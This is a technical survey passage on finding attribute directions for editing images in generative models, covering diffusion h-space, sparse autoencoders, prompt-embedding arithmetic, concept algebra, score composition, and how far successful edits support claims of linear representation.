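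To find $\Delta h_t$, Kwon and colleagues train a small network that takes the current activations as input and outputs the change. The training loss uses CLIP to reward a change from the original to the edited image that matches the change from the text "face" to "smiling face". A second term penalises unnecessary differences. The diffusion model stays frozen, and training takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

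Because this network can give each photograph a different $\Delta h_t$, a successful edit doesn't show that an attribute has the same direction in every image. Kwon and colleagues tested that separately by optimising a smile vector for one face and adding it to others, which also smiled. When they instead optimised a change directly in the noise estimate, it distorted the other faces. Averaging the smile vectors from 20 faces gave almost the same edits as the individual vectors, even when they also averaged over the editing steps.

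Larger multiples of the smile vector gave stronger smiles, and negative multiples reduced the smile, although training had used only positive ones. Adding the vectors for "young" and "sad" produced both changes. Random vectors of the same length as the smile vector changed the face only a little and left it realistic, so h-space tolerates some error in a direction.

All this evidence is example pictures. The numbers in the 2022 paper come from a survey in which 80 people compared the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each edit. Participants preferred the h-space edits 95 percent of the time for ordinary face attributes and 63 percent for styles and identities absent from the training data. But the small network produced these edits, so the survey measures the quality of the method rather than how well one vector transfers.

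Kwon and colleagues also noted that their edits seldom changed the overall style. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) has since found that, in a latent diffusion model, the h-space activations of different artists' pictures form separate clusters, which stay separate as noise increases. This shows that h-space contains information about style, but it doesn't show that a single vector can give any picture Van Gogh's style.

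### Directions with and without labels

Haas and colleagues found that many of the methods developed for GANs also work in h-space, without CLIP. They generated faces, stored the activations at every step, and ran principal component analysis separately for each step. Moving along several of the components changed pose, gender, age or smiling. Random vectors of the same length had little effect, and longer ones damaged the image. The components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, perhaps because those pictures are less aligned than portraits.

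Principal components mostly missed small local changes such as closing the eyes. To find directions for these changes, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the U-Net's output with respect to $h_t$ to compute which h-space directions changed the predicted noise most for a single image. Some of these directions opened the mouth or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces.

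*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts Voynov and Babenko's method, which trains a second network to recognise which direction produced an edit. In a GAN, limiting the length of the vectors keeps the edited codes near the prior, but h-space has no prior, so nobody knows in advance which activations are normal. In a first version for handwritten digits, training found directions that turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern. Zhang and colleagues then added a discriminator that compares edited pictures with unedited ones, to keep the edits realistic.

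In their supervised method, Haas and colleagues used a classifier to pick the generated faces that scored highest and lowest for an attribute, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the attribute's direction. As in GANs, moving along one of these directions also changed other attributes. The table shows how much two edits changed five attributes, as scored by CLIP, before and after projecting out the other four attributes' directions.

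| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, projected | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, projected | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection removed most of the change in age and gender, but the effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, nearly as large as the effect on glasses. Projection also did almost nothing to remove the glasses that came with old age. As in StyleGAN's W, making the vectors perpendicular does not make their effects independent. CLIP may also confuse some of these attributes, which would distort the scores.

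### Directions from attention weights

SeFa computes directions from a GAN's weights alone. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, extended this to diffusion models. Their method uses a self-attention layer, in which every position of the U-Net's grid gathers information from the other positions. Three weight matrices control this: the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which positions matter to each other, and the value matrix, $W_V$, determines what they pass on. Anand and colleagues combine them as

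$$C = \sum_{i \in \{Q,\,K,\,V\}} W_i^{\top} W_i$$

and use the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues as directions. They add these vectors to the layer's input between steps $0.8T$ and $0.5T$. On faces, the leading vectors changed broad attributes such as age and gender, and later ones changed smaller regions.

For SeFa, the eigenvectors follow exactly from the first linear step of the generator. Here the derivation needs strong approximations, because attention is nonlinear. It assumes that the layer's input is uncorrelated and has equal variance in every direction, which is plausible only at high noise levels. It also replaces $S^{\top}S$ with the identity matrix, where $S$ contains the attention weights. The two are equal only if each position attends to exactly one position and no two attend to the same one. The formula is therefore better treated as a rule of thumb, whose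 usefulness depends on how well the edits work.

Anand and colleagues tested 15 directions on 100 face images each. Their edited faces were more similar in identity to the originals than those made with Kwon and colleagues' method (0.82 against 0.75), and the changes matched their text descriptions better (0.75 against 0.62). The text score compares only the direction of a change, and neither score measures its strength, so weaker edits may have had an advantage. Anand and colleagues' method needs no training images and took 3 seconds per edit. The other four methods took between 79 seconds and a day, so the time saving is much larger than the 60 percent they state.

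### Sparse autoencoders

An h-space direction may mix several attributes because each channel contributes to many of them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these attributes by rewriting the activations as a much longer vector in which most entries are close to zero. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing the activations and the total size of the entries. Ideally, each entry then represents one recognisable feature.

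*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained such an autoencoder on h-space activations from the noisier half of the denoising process. The autoencoder turned the 512 numbers at each grid position into 65,536. Only about 1 percent of these entries had an average value above a small threshold, but the reconstructions still closely matched the original activations (cosine similarity 0.993).

Earlier work had usually trained sparse autoencoders without labels and interpreted the entries afterwards. He and colleagues instead learned a linear map from the sparse entries to an h-space edit for each attribute, using 1,000 photographs and a CLIP-based loss like Kwon and colleagues'. They then chose the entry with the largest weights. With a single entry $i$, the edit at grid position $p$ is

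$$\Delta h_p = a\, z_{p,i}\, w_i$$

where $a$ is the strength, $z_{p,i}$ the value of the entry at that position, and $w_i$ a fixed vector. The direction is the same for every face, but its strength at each position depends on where the entry is active. This could help with mouths in different places, which a fixed vector for the whole grid cannot follow. It also means that a face gets no edit at all where the entry is zero, so the method does not add the same vector to every image.

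He and colleagues scored each edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes. They also used a face recognition network to check whether the person stayed the same. The table compares their results with Kwon and colleagues' method, and higher is better for both measures.

| Attribute | Precision, sparse | Precision, Kwon | Identity, sparse | Identity, Kwon |
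|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

With only 32 images per attribute and standard deviations between 0.6 and 2.3, most of the differences in precision could be due to chance. The improvement in identity is clearer. For smiling, a weaker edit probably does not explain that improvement, because both methods matched the text equally well.

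A single entry did not detect an attribute reliably, though. Linear probes that used only the best entry for an attribute were 66 to 76 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 16 entries, accuracy rose to between 82 and 99 percent. But using more entries made the smile edit less precise. The additional entries probably include features that usually accompany a smile, which help a probe recognise the smile but change other parts of the face in an edit. So even after this training, an attribute such as smiling is spread over several entries.

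### One direction at many noise levels

Kwon and colleagues could reuse one vector throughout the editing steps. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* tested how far such reuse could extend, using a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One set of linear probes used activations from the generation process to predict the class of the finished picture, and did better than chance even when the image was still very noisy. Another set used activations for labelled photographs with noise added. These probes were close to chance at high noise but more than 80 percent accurate at low noise.

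The difference makes sense because heavy noise hides a photograph's content, while in deterministic generation the starting noise already determines the final picture. Directions computed from the noised photographs were similar at low and intermediate noise levels but poorly aligned with those at high noise, so a vector can work over many steps without working over all of them.

The method that came out of these tests steers differently depending on the noise level. At intermediate and low noise, it adds one fixed vector to the activations of a chosen layer. This vector is found by training a nonlinear classifier on activations and extracting the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. At high noise, the method corrects the noisy image directly, using the difference between two simple denoisers, one based on the target class and the other on all the training images.

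These simple denoisers treat the images as Gaussian. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* supports this approximation at moderate to high noise, where it found that the output of trained diffusion models is mostly that of a Gaussian model with the mean and covariance of the training data. Such a model is linear in the pixels, so adding a vector to the noisy image can shift the rough layout or colour, but it cannot fit a smile to different faces, just as the pixel arithmetic of 2015 could not.

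On CIFAR-10, a classifier recognised the target class in 96.6 percent of the steered images, compared with 77.1 percent for the best earlier method that needed no additional training and 86.0 percent for steering with a classifier trained on noisy images. Image quality, measured by FID (lower is better), was 41.4, compared with 73.9 for the training-free method and 41.9 for the noisy-image classifier. Generation was 16 times as fast as with the training-free method. These figures are for both kinds of steering together, so the fixed vector accounts for only part of the results.

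### Models without a bottleneck

Many newer image generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, which keeps the same number of positions and channels from layer to layer. These models have no narrowest layer, and therefore no h-space, so researchers have to choose which layer to edit. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* extends its method to SiT-XL/2, a transformer that denoises compressed images, so the approach does not depend on a bottleneck. As He and colleagues recount, Huang and others trained a sparse autoencoder on diffusion transformers in 2025. Its features were useful for classification but gave only limited control over image content.

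In a 2025 essay, Schaerf looked for the most important layers by generating two images in parallel and, at every step, copying one layer's activations from the second into the first. Some layers transferred mainly the structure of the image, others its content, and others its colours and surface details. This division also appeared in two transformer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The most important layers were in the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, but late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

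The test copies all of a layer's activations at once, so it shows what kind of information the layer carries but not whether adding a vector would change one attribute. Still, the result makes it less likely that the narrowest layer is always the best place to look, even in a U-Net.

### The claim that the semantic latent space is gone

In 2024, Schaerf suggested that image generators were moving away from traditional latent spaces or losing them, but called the research very preliminary. Diffusion models have a different set of activations at every step. In Stable Diffusion, h-space has 81,920 numbers per step, 160 times as many as StyleGAN's W, and they still form a spatial grid. The 2025 essay added that no single layer determines the whole output, which agrees with the result of Haas and colleagues' swap.

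Diffusion models appear to lack a single compact code with meaningful directions. In a GAN, one vector determines the image, and edits are made to that same vector. In a diffusion model, the starting noise determines the image, but the useful directions are mostly in the activations. The h-space edits show that diffusion models have meaningful directions even without a single code.

A stronger version of the claim is that the activations themselves lack a meaningful organisation. The main evidence comes from *ColorwAI* (Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma, 2024), which trained a StyleGAN2 model and a diffusion model on historical textiles. It assigned each picture one of 19 main colours and used linear classifiers to find a direction for each colour, from 1,000 codes in W and 1,000 inverted pictures in the diffusion model. In W, similar colours had similar directions, with beige close to yellow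 and blue close to green. In h-space, the two most similar directions were those for a blue and an orange-yellow.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The diffusion model's h-space had about 18,000 entries, against 512 in W, so 1,000 examples leave much more random error in its directions. Schaerf and colleagues also edited h-space only at denoising step 350, when the outline of the picture was already visible. They did not test Kwon and colleagues' method, but recommended doing so. The angles between directions also depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce, so unnatural angles do not rule out useful edits.

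The edits worked about equally often in StyleGAN and the diffusion model. With the best method for each model, the main colour became the intended one in 29 percent of the StyleGAN pictures and 25 percent of the diffusion pictures. When near misses also counted, the scores were 0.89 for StyleGAN and 0.90 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's success varied much more from colour to colour, and its edits tended to drift towards the same few colours.

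## Arithmetic on prompts and on noise predictions

A text-to-image model takes a prompt as input, which the GANs of 2015 did not. A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector called an embedding. The image generator receives these embeddings at every denoising step. Someone editing an image can therefore do arithmetic on the embeddings, or on the noise predictions that the generator makes for different prompts, rather than on the generator's activations. Either kind of edit can add a smile, but a smile vector among the embeddings may only reflect how the text encoder arranges the meanings of words, and reveal little about how the generator represents faces.

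### Adding a vector to one word

In 2024, Baumann, Krause and colleagues, in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, computed such vectors from pairs of prompts. For age, they encoded "a young person" and "an old person" and subtracted the first embedding of "person" from the second. The same word has two different embeddings because the encoder adjusts each token to its context. Averaging over many pairs gives a direction $d$, and the edit is

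$$e_k' = e_k + \alpha d$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of the token for the chosen subject. In a prompt about a woman and a man, adding $d$ to "woman" ages mainly her. The text encoder here was CLIP's, in which a token takes in only the words before it. The method therefore works for "old person" but not for "person wearing a colourful outfit".

Plain differences had side effects. A direction for the price of a vehicle also turned the car to face the other way. Baumann and colleagues therefore also trained directions through the image generator. They computed its noise predictions for a neutral prompt, an "old" prompt and a "young" prompt, and adjusted $d$ until adding $\alpha d$ to the neutral prompt shifted the prediction by $\alpha$ times the difference between "old" and "young". In Stable Diffusion XL, the trained directions had clearly fewer side effects than plain differences when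 the edit reduced an attribute, but scored about the same when it increased one.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) returned to plain differences and had a large language model write 100 prompts in contrasting pairs. Their method averages the embeddings of the words that express each side of the attribute, such as "old" and "young", subtracts one mean from the other, and scales the result to length one. If the prompts mostly describe old men and young women, the age vector also changes gender, just as it would with unbalanced photographs. Prompts are much easier to balance than photographs, because one can write the missing combinations.

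The language model also chooses which tokens to change. To add a smile, it selects "man" in "a man" but "sad" in "a sad man". Ekin and Gandelsman compared this choice with two simpler rules. They measured each edit's success with a model that answers questions about pictures, and the change to the whole image with DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to people.

| Tokens changed | Success of the edit | Change to the whole image |
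|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Changing only selected tokens kept 86 percent of the effect of changing all of them, while altering the image 59 percent as much. Because the edits differ in strength, the table shows a good compromise but does not establish that selecting tokens is better overall.

To control strength, the method searches for a useful range of $\alpha$. It first sets the limit at how far the example prompts extend along the vector, then doubles it as long as the picture stays similar enough to the original. It then places several values of $\alpha$ in the range and moves them until neighbouring pictures differ by about the same amount. The search generates about 14 pictures per prompt and takes 26 seconds. The search is needed because equal steps in $\alpha$ do not produce equal changes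 in the image. Baumann and colleagues had likewise found that pictures changed smoothly near the embeddings of real words, but sometimes abruptly along longer paths.

### Encoder or generator

Baumann and colleagues learned directions with Stable Diffusion XL and applied them, without retraining, to other generators that share one of its text encoders, including one group that does not use diffusion. The generators have different weights, so the directions must work at least partly because of the shared embeddings.

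The generator also contributes to unintended changes. When Baumann and colleagues made a woman sitting on a sofa look older, the sofa and the plants behind her also changed, though they had altered only the token "woman". They attribute this to correlations that the diffusion model has learned between people and their surroundings. Skipping the edit in the first few denoising steps, which determine the layout, removed much of these extra changes.

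Ekin and Gandelsman describe a failure that distinguishes the encoder's role from the generator's more clearly. Their generator drew five fingers whether the prompt asked for a five-fingered or a six-fingered hand. The two prompts have different embeddings, so one can compute a vector between them, but the generator does not turn that difference into a sixth finger. An edit of this kind works only if the encoder represents the attribute consistently and the generator has learned to respond to it.

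### Lining up two prompts

Blending two whole prompts is harder than changing one word. One prompt may mention a man before the cat in his arms, and another may mention the cat first. Both describe the same scene, but their second tokens, say, may have nothing to do with each other. Interpolating token by token then mixes unrelated words. Huberman, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending*, line the prompts up first, in two stages. A language model rewrites both as descriptions with the same fields, such as objects and lighting, in the same order and with parallel wording. Each token $j$ of the second description is then matched with similar tokens $i$ in the same field of the first, with a preference for similar positions. If $A_{ij}$ are the weights of the matches, which sum to one for every $j$, the blended embedding is

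$$e_j = (1-\alpha)\sum_i A_{ij}\, v_i^{\text{first}} + \alpha\, v_j^{\text{second}}$$

The test used 540 image-instruction pairs, each edited at six strengths. In the table, lower unevenness and higher agreement with the intended change are better.

| Version | Unevenness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interpolation | 1.157 | 0.189 |
| Rewriting only | 0.713 | 0.198 |
| Matching tokens only | 0.749 | 0.051 |
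| Both | 0.530 | 0.393 |

Matching tokens without rewriting made agreement much worse, so the matches are useful only between descriptions that already have the same structure. Kontinuous Kontext, an editor trained to control the strength of edits, was still smoother (0.246) but agreed less with the intended change (0.259).

Huberman and colleagues conclude that the text embeddings already contain a continuous semantic structure and that the generator has a "largely passive role" in rendering it. Their results support the first claim better than the second. They used two generators, each with its own text encoder, so the experiments cannot separate the encoder's contribution from the generator's. The failure to draw the sixth finger is also evidence against a passive generator.

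### Directions for images built up in scales

Visual autoregressive models generate a picture by predicting a very coarse version and then adding corrections at finer and finer scales, rather than by denoising. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, Infinity, which has 13 scales, from a single position to a 64 × 64 grid. Infinity passes its text embeddings through a small additional network that fits them to the image model. The paper does its arithmetic on the output of this network, so the directions depend partly on the image model.

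In the simplest version, Yang and colleagues compare "A cat" with "A fat cat". They average the vectors for "A" and "fat" in the second prompt, subtract the vector for "A" in the first, and add the resulting direction to "A". Baumann and colleagues use the noun instead. When Yang and colleagues added the direction to "cat", the image showed a different cat, and adding it to "ground" had no meaningful effect. The right token apparently depends on the model and on how the direction is computed.

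Their main method learns the direction from a single picture of a fat cat. It trains one vector that makes the prompt "a cat" reproduce this picture, and another that does the same for "a fat cat". If $\phi$ stands for the picture and $\mu$ for the average of everything a prompt can produce, the difference between the two vectors is

$$(\phi - \mu_{\text{cat}}) - (\phi - \mu_{\text{fat cat}}) = \mu_{\text{fat cat}} - \mu_{\text{cat}}$$

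Ideally, subtraction cancels the features of the particular cat and leaves a difference of means, as in the oldest method for GANs. In practice, the vectors are imperfectly trained, so the cancellation may be incomplete.

The direction from the fat cat also worked on a chair. Learning the direction, instead of using the plain token difference, modestly improved scores given by a vision-language model. The score for achieving the requested edit rose from 5.05 to 5.37, and the score for leaving a second characteristic unchanged rose from 5.30 to 5.46. The method had trouble with colour changes, and it could not give a woman cat-like styling, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the limits of the underlying model.

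### Directions from the generator's own variation

All these methods need someone to name the attribute. *ELROND* looks for directions within a single prompt, such as "a picture of a cat", from which a diffusion model can make many different cats. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, generate 10,000 pictures from the prompt and repeatedly pick two of them. They add noise to the first and let the model estimate the clean image $f$. They then calculate how the embedding of "cat" would have to change for this estimate to move towards the second picture, $x_2$. The gradient of the squared error is

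$$g = 2J^{\top}(f - x_2)$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the estimate with respect to the embedding. Any difference between the pictures that the embedding cannot influence drops out, because $J^{\top}$ sends it to zero. PCA or a sparse autoencoder then splits 10,000 such gradients into separate directions.

Skierś and colleagues first checked this on drawings of simple shapes with known attributes. For squares, which varied in three ways, and triangles, which varied in four, the method found the right number of dimensions, and about 95 percent of the space it recovered was correct. For circles it found eight dimensions instead of six. This test can't show whether each direction matches one attribute, because it scores only the space that the directions span together, and rotating them within that space would not change the score.

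In a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, adding one of the discovered directions to "cat" changed the picture by an average DreamSim distance of 0.230, compared with 0.068 for a random vector of the same length. The ratio was about three for all five concepts tested. As in the GANs that Wang and Ponce studied, many directions in the generator's input barely affect its output. The larger effect of the discovered directions is expected because the method selects them by the generator's response, but it makes them better evidence about the generator than a difference between two prompts.

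Fast models trained to imitate slower ones tend to produce similar images. Adding three random *ELROND* directions to each prompt brought the variety of the fast model's cats much closer to that of the original model, and FID fell from 38.8 to 19.9. For "monster", FID fell only from 104.0 to 99.6. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions have no clear interpretation.

### Concept algebra

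The other place for arithmetic is the generator's output. At each step, the predicted noise $\epsilon$ determines the score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image $x_t$ more probable:

$$s(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy images at step $t$. Every prompt gives its own score, which has as many entries as the image the model denoises.

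Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, treat a concept such as style as a subspace of these scores. To turn "a portrait of a mathematician" into a Fauvist painting, their method does the following at every denoising step:

1. It computes the scores for several prompts that differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style".
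2. It subtracts the first of these scores from the others. The differences span the style subspace.
3. It forms the matrix $P$ that projects any vector onto this subspace.
4. It replaces the style part of the original score by that of a new prompt, "Fauvism style":

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-P)\,s_{\text{orig}} + P\,s_{\text{new}}$$

A concept with two values, such as smiling or gloomy, needs only two prompts and has a one-dimensional subspace. This subspace depends on the current noisy image, unlike an attribute direction in a GAN, so the method recomputes it at every step.

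For this to work, the image must have one part that depends only on style, another that depends only on content, and a remainder that depends on neither. Wang and colleagues call this causal separability. The probability of an image is then a product with one factor for each part. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score is also a sum:

$$s = s_{\text{style}} + s_{\text{content}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

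Changing the style changes only the first term. The assumption fails for sex and species because male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a picture shows "male" independently of the species. As Wang and colleagues had predicted, the method failed when they tried to edit this pair.

The edit can contain an error even when the pair is separable. Substituting the sum into the edit gives the intended score plus $P(s_{\text{content}}^{\text{new}} - s_{\text{content}}^{\text{orig}})$. This extra term vanishes if the two prompts have the same content or if the style and content subspaces are orthogonal. Otherwise, the edit also brings in some content from the new prompt.

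A 2023 test of concept algebra used Stable Diffusion to generate 49 unlikely combinations, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the results and chose concept algebra as the most faithful in 48 percent of cases. They chose adding the whole score of the style prompt in 16 percent and writing the combination as a prompt in another 16 percent. In the remaining 20 percent, all the pictures were bad. Concept algebra also allowed targets that no prompt describes. For example, averaging the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" within the sex subspace produced androgynous nurses.

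Wang and colleagues argue that the subspaces follow from probability theory and not from any particular architecture. If so, any generator that had learned the right distribution of pictures for each prompt would have them, however it stored style and content internally. The success of concept algebra would then be evidence that the model has learned this distribution well enough, but only weak evidence about how its activations are organised.

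### Bread in Japanese cuisine

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, tested the independence assumption in a case where it is doubtful. They treated regional cuisine as the style and ingredients as the content, and projected the model's outputs for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace. If ingredients had no influence there, the outputs would form one tight cluster per cuisine. They measured the clustering with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, before and after correcting for each ingredient's average and spread. A large improvement after the correction means that the ingredients had affected the projected outputs.

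The score rose from 0.33 to 0.61 when the prompts described an ingredient "in" a regional cuisine, but only from 0.61 to 0.63 when they described "food in" a regional cuisine "made with" the ingredient. Since the concepts were the same, separability depends partly on the prompts' wording. Interference was severe for foods with strong regional ties. An attempt to turn bread into Japanese cuisine raised the score from −0.17 to 0.54 and produced sushi with a top that looked like bread. Edits to the cooking method often changed the food's surroundings but not the food itself. However, Zeng and colleagues used a single prompt for each region, which may have made sushi stand for all of Japanese cuisine.

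### When adding scores works

A simpler method just adds scores. To combine two prompts, one uses $s_1 + s_2 - s_b$, where $s_b$ belongs to a background such as an empty scene. This has the same form as the equation for the smiling man. Since scores are gradients of logarithms, the sum is the score of the combined distribution

$$\hat p(x) \propto \frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

This holds for clean images, but denoising needs the score of $\hat p$ after noise is added to it, and the model supplies scores for distributions that had noise added before they were combined. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points out that adding noise and combining do not commute.

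Two one-dimensional Gaussians with variances of 0.1 and 10 show the size of the error. Averaging their scores should give a Gaussian with a variance of 0.198. With added noise of variance 1, the correct variance is 1.198, but averaging the scores of the two noisy Gaussians, which have variances of 1.1 and 11, gives 2. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) proves that deterministic denoising with the averaged scores ends at the geometric mean of the two original variances, which here is 1, about five times the correct 0.198. The weights also matter, because sums whose weights do not add up to one match no well-defined distribution under the noising process, according to *Steer Away From Mode Collisions* (2025).

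Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, found conditions under which adding scores is exact. They call a combination correct if it looks like each original distribution in the relevant respect, for example like $p_1$ in the lower left corner and $p_2$ in the upper right. Suppose each distribution changes only its own set of pixels and matches the background everywhere else, and these sets are independent of each other. Because the noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, each region behaves as if it were denoised separately, and the sum of scores produces the correct combination. The same holds if the parts separate only after a rotation of the pixel space, because a rotation leaves the distribution of Gaussian noise unchanged. For curved transformations, the formula for $\hat p$ still describes the correct combination,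 but ordinary denoising may fail to sample it.

Their experiments used computer-drawn scenes, with one distribution for an object at each of nine locations. With an empty scene as the background, adding scores placed several objects correctly, but the results got worse as the number of objects grew, partly because objects cast shadows on each other's regions. With "one object anywhere" as the background, the same nine distributions failed to combine, and the result often had no objects. With Stable Diffusion XL, "dog" combined well with "red hat" but not with "horse", because "dog" and "horse" each describe the main subject of the image.

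Soiffer and colleagues saw a similar contrast in pictures of rooms. Couches mostly combined with paintings but often failed to combine with coffee tables, which also need floor space. Running 16 candidate images in parallel and favouring those that fit the intended combination fixed this, but only when the training data contained enough rooms with both objects.

### What arithmetic is still used for

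Many people now edit pictures by writing an instruction, and most simple changes need no vector. Arithmetic remains useful mainly for controlling how much something changes. Huberman and colleagues note that language can specify the direction of a change but gives little control over its size. Yang and colleagues compared a learned direction with instruction editors that were given the words "slightly", "moderately" and "extremely". When asked for an apple-shaped cake, the instruction editors turned the cake into an apple, while the learned direction reshaped it gradually. Thirty participants preferred the arithmetic's results for following the request in 43 percent of cases, against 27 percent for the best instruction editor. Ekin and Gandelsman combined the two approaches by adding their vectors to the text input of an instruction editor, Qwen-Image-Edit. Their success score rose to 0.63,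 from 0.38 with an ordinary text-to-image model. SliderEdit, a slider trained for the purpose, reached 0.75, but its steps were less even.

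## From a successful edit to a claim about the representation

An attribute vector can change a picture when one adds it to a GAN's latent code, to a U-Net's activations or to the embedding of a prompt. Going from there to a claim about what the model has learned takes several more steps. Written out, the usual argument is:

1. Adding the vector $v$ reliably changes attribute $A$.
2. It changes little else.
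3. So the model represents $A$ as $v$.
4. So the model has a separate concept of $A$.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations about pictures. Steps 3 and 4 are inferences about the model, and they can be wrong even when both observations are right.

### Whether the edit works reliably

Researchers usually choose which edits to publish, so a page of good examples is weak evidence for step 1. Word analogies have the same problem, because the famous "king" and "queen" example doesn't show how often other analogies work. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75 percent on one analogy test but below 30 percent on BATS, a larger one.

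Even the 75 percent needs care, because the usual scoring does not allow the three input words as answers. Take the question "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?" and write the vector of the right answer as

$$d = c + (b - a) + e$$

where $e$ is the error of the analogy. The sum $b - a + c$ is then at a distance of $\lVert e \rVert$ from the right answer and $\lVert b - a \rVert$ from the input word $c$. If $c$ were allowed, the right answer would win only when the error is shorter than the difference vector. Related words tend to have similar vectors, so $b - a$ is often short and $c$ would often win. Without $c$ in the race, an answer can be right even if $b - a$ contributed nothing. For example, "pears" may simply be the closest remaining word to "pear". Real tests compare angles instead of distances, but the same competition arises.

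Image edits have no such exclusion. If $v$ has no effect, the generator returns the starting face, so the failure is visible. The risk is in how the faces are chosen. The best way to answer the objection is to draw the starting codes at random, fix the step size in advance, and report how many edited pictures gained the attribute.

Shen and colleagues came close to this when they averaged the change in score over 2,000 generated faces, but an average doesn't show how many edits failed. Their smile direction raised the average smile score by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could mean that 60 percent of the faces changed completely and the rest not at all, or that every face changed partly.

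### Whether the rest stays the same

Nobody can check everything else in a picture, and a vector can also change correlated attributes for which no classifier has labels. A good face generator turns almost any ordinary code into a coherent face, so an intact nose and a believable background do not show that $v$ is specific to smiling.

The reply is to treat specificity as a comparison. If $v$ changes smiling far more than other vectors do, for the same amount of change in the rest of the picture, then the generator's general competence can't be the explanation. This needs controls:

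| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Whether any step of that size would do |
| The same recipe with shuffled labels | Whether the labels contributed anything |
| The same sum on the pixels | Whether the arithmetic needs the model at all |
| Random starting codes, with every result counted | How often the edit fails |
| The same edit in a network never trained to generate | Whether the result is specific to generators |

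Random vectors of equal length are the most common control, but they are fairly easy to beat. Most directions in a GAN's latent space barely affect the image, so a vector can outperform random ones just by lying among the few that affect it strongly. The control is harder to beat if the random vectors are lengthened until they change the image as much as $v$ does. Shuffled labels instead reproduce the random error that small groups introduce into a difference of means.

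In 2015, Radford and colleagues also applied the arithmetic directly to pixels as a control, and it failed because the faces were not aligned. The comparison therefore somewhat favors the latent space. A stricter test would use portraits with the eyes and mouth always in the same place, because pixel arithmetic would also get the position of the smile right.

*Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) provides the last control. It uses VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs rather than generate them. The method runs two sets of photographs through the network, one with an attribute and one without, to obtain an attribute vector $w$ in the network's feature space. It then moves the features $\phi(x)$ of a new photograph $x$ to $\phi(x) + \alpha w$ and maps the result back to pixels. Like latent arithmetic, the method assumes that $w$ isolates the intended change.

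If a smile appears this way, the result would suggest that straight attribute directions are common in networks trained on photographs, whatever their task. It can't be evidence about how a generator stores smiles, because no generator was used. To support a claim about generators in particular, the edit would have to work better in a generator than in the classifier.

### Readable or used

Step 3 is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in their activations. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear probes or steering vectors.

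The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because if one feature turns out not to be a direction, others still could be. A working smile vector supports the weak version by giving evidence that the model represents smiling as a direction, but it is no evidence about glasses or age.

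Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every such claim name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. One of their examples is a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the feature was redefined as whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, probes on the same model reached 99 percent accuracy in the fourth of seven layers.

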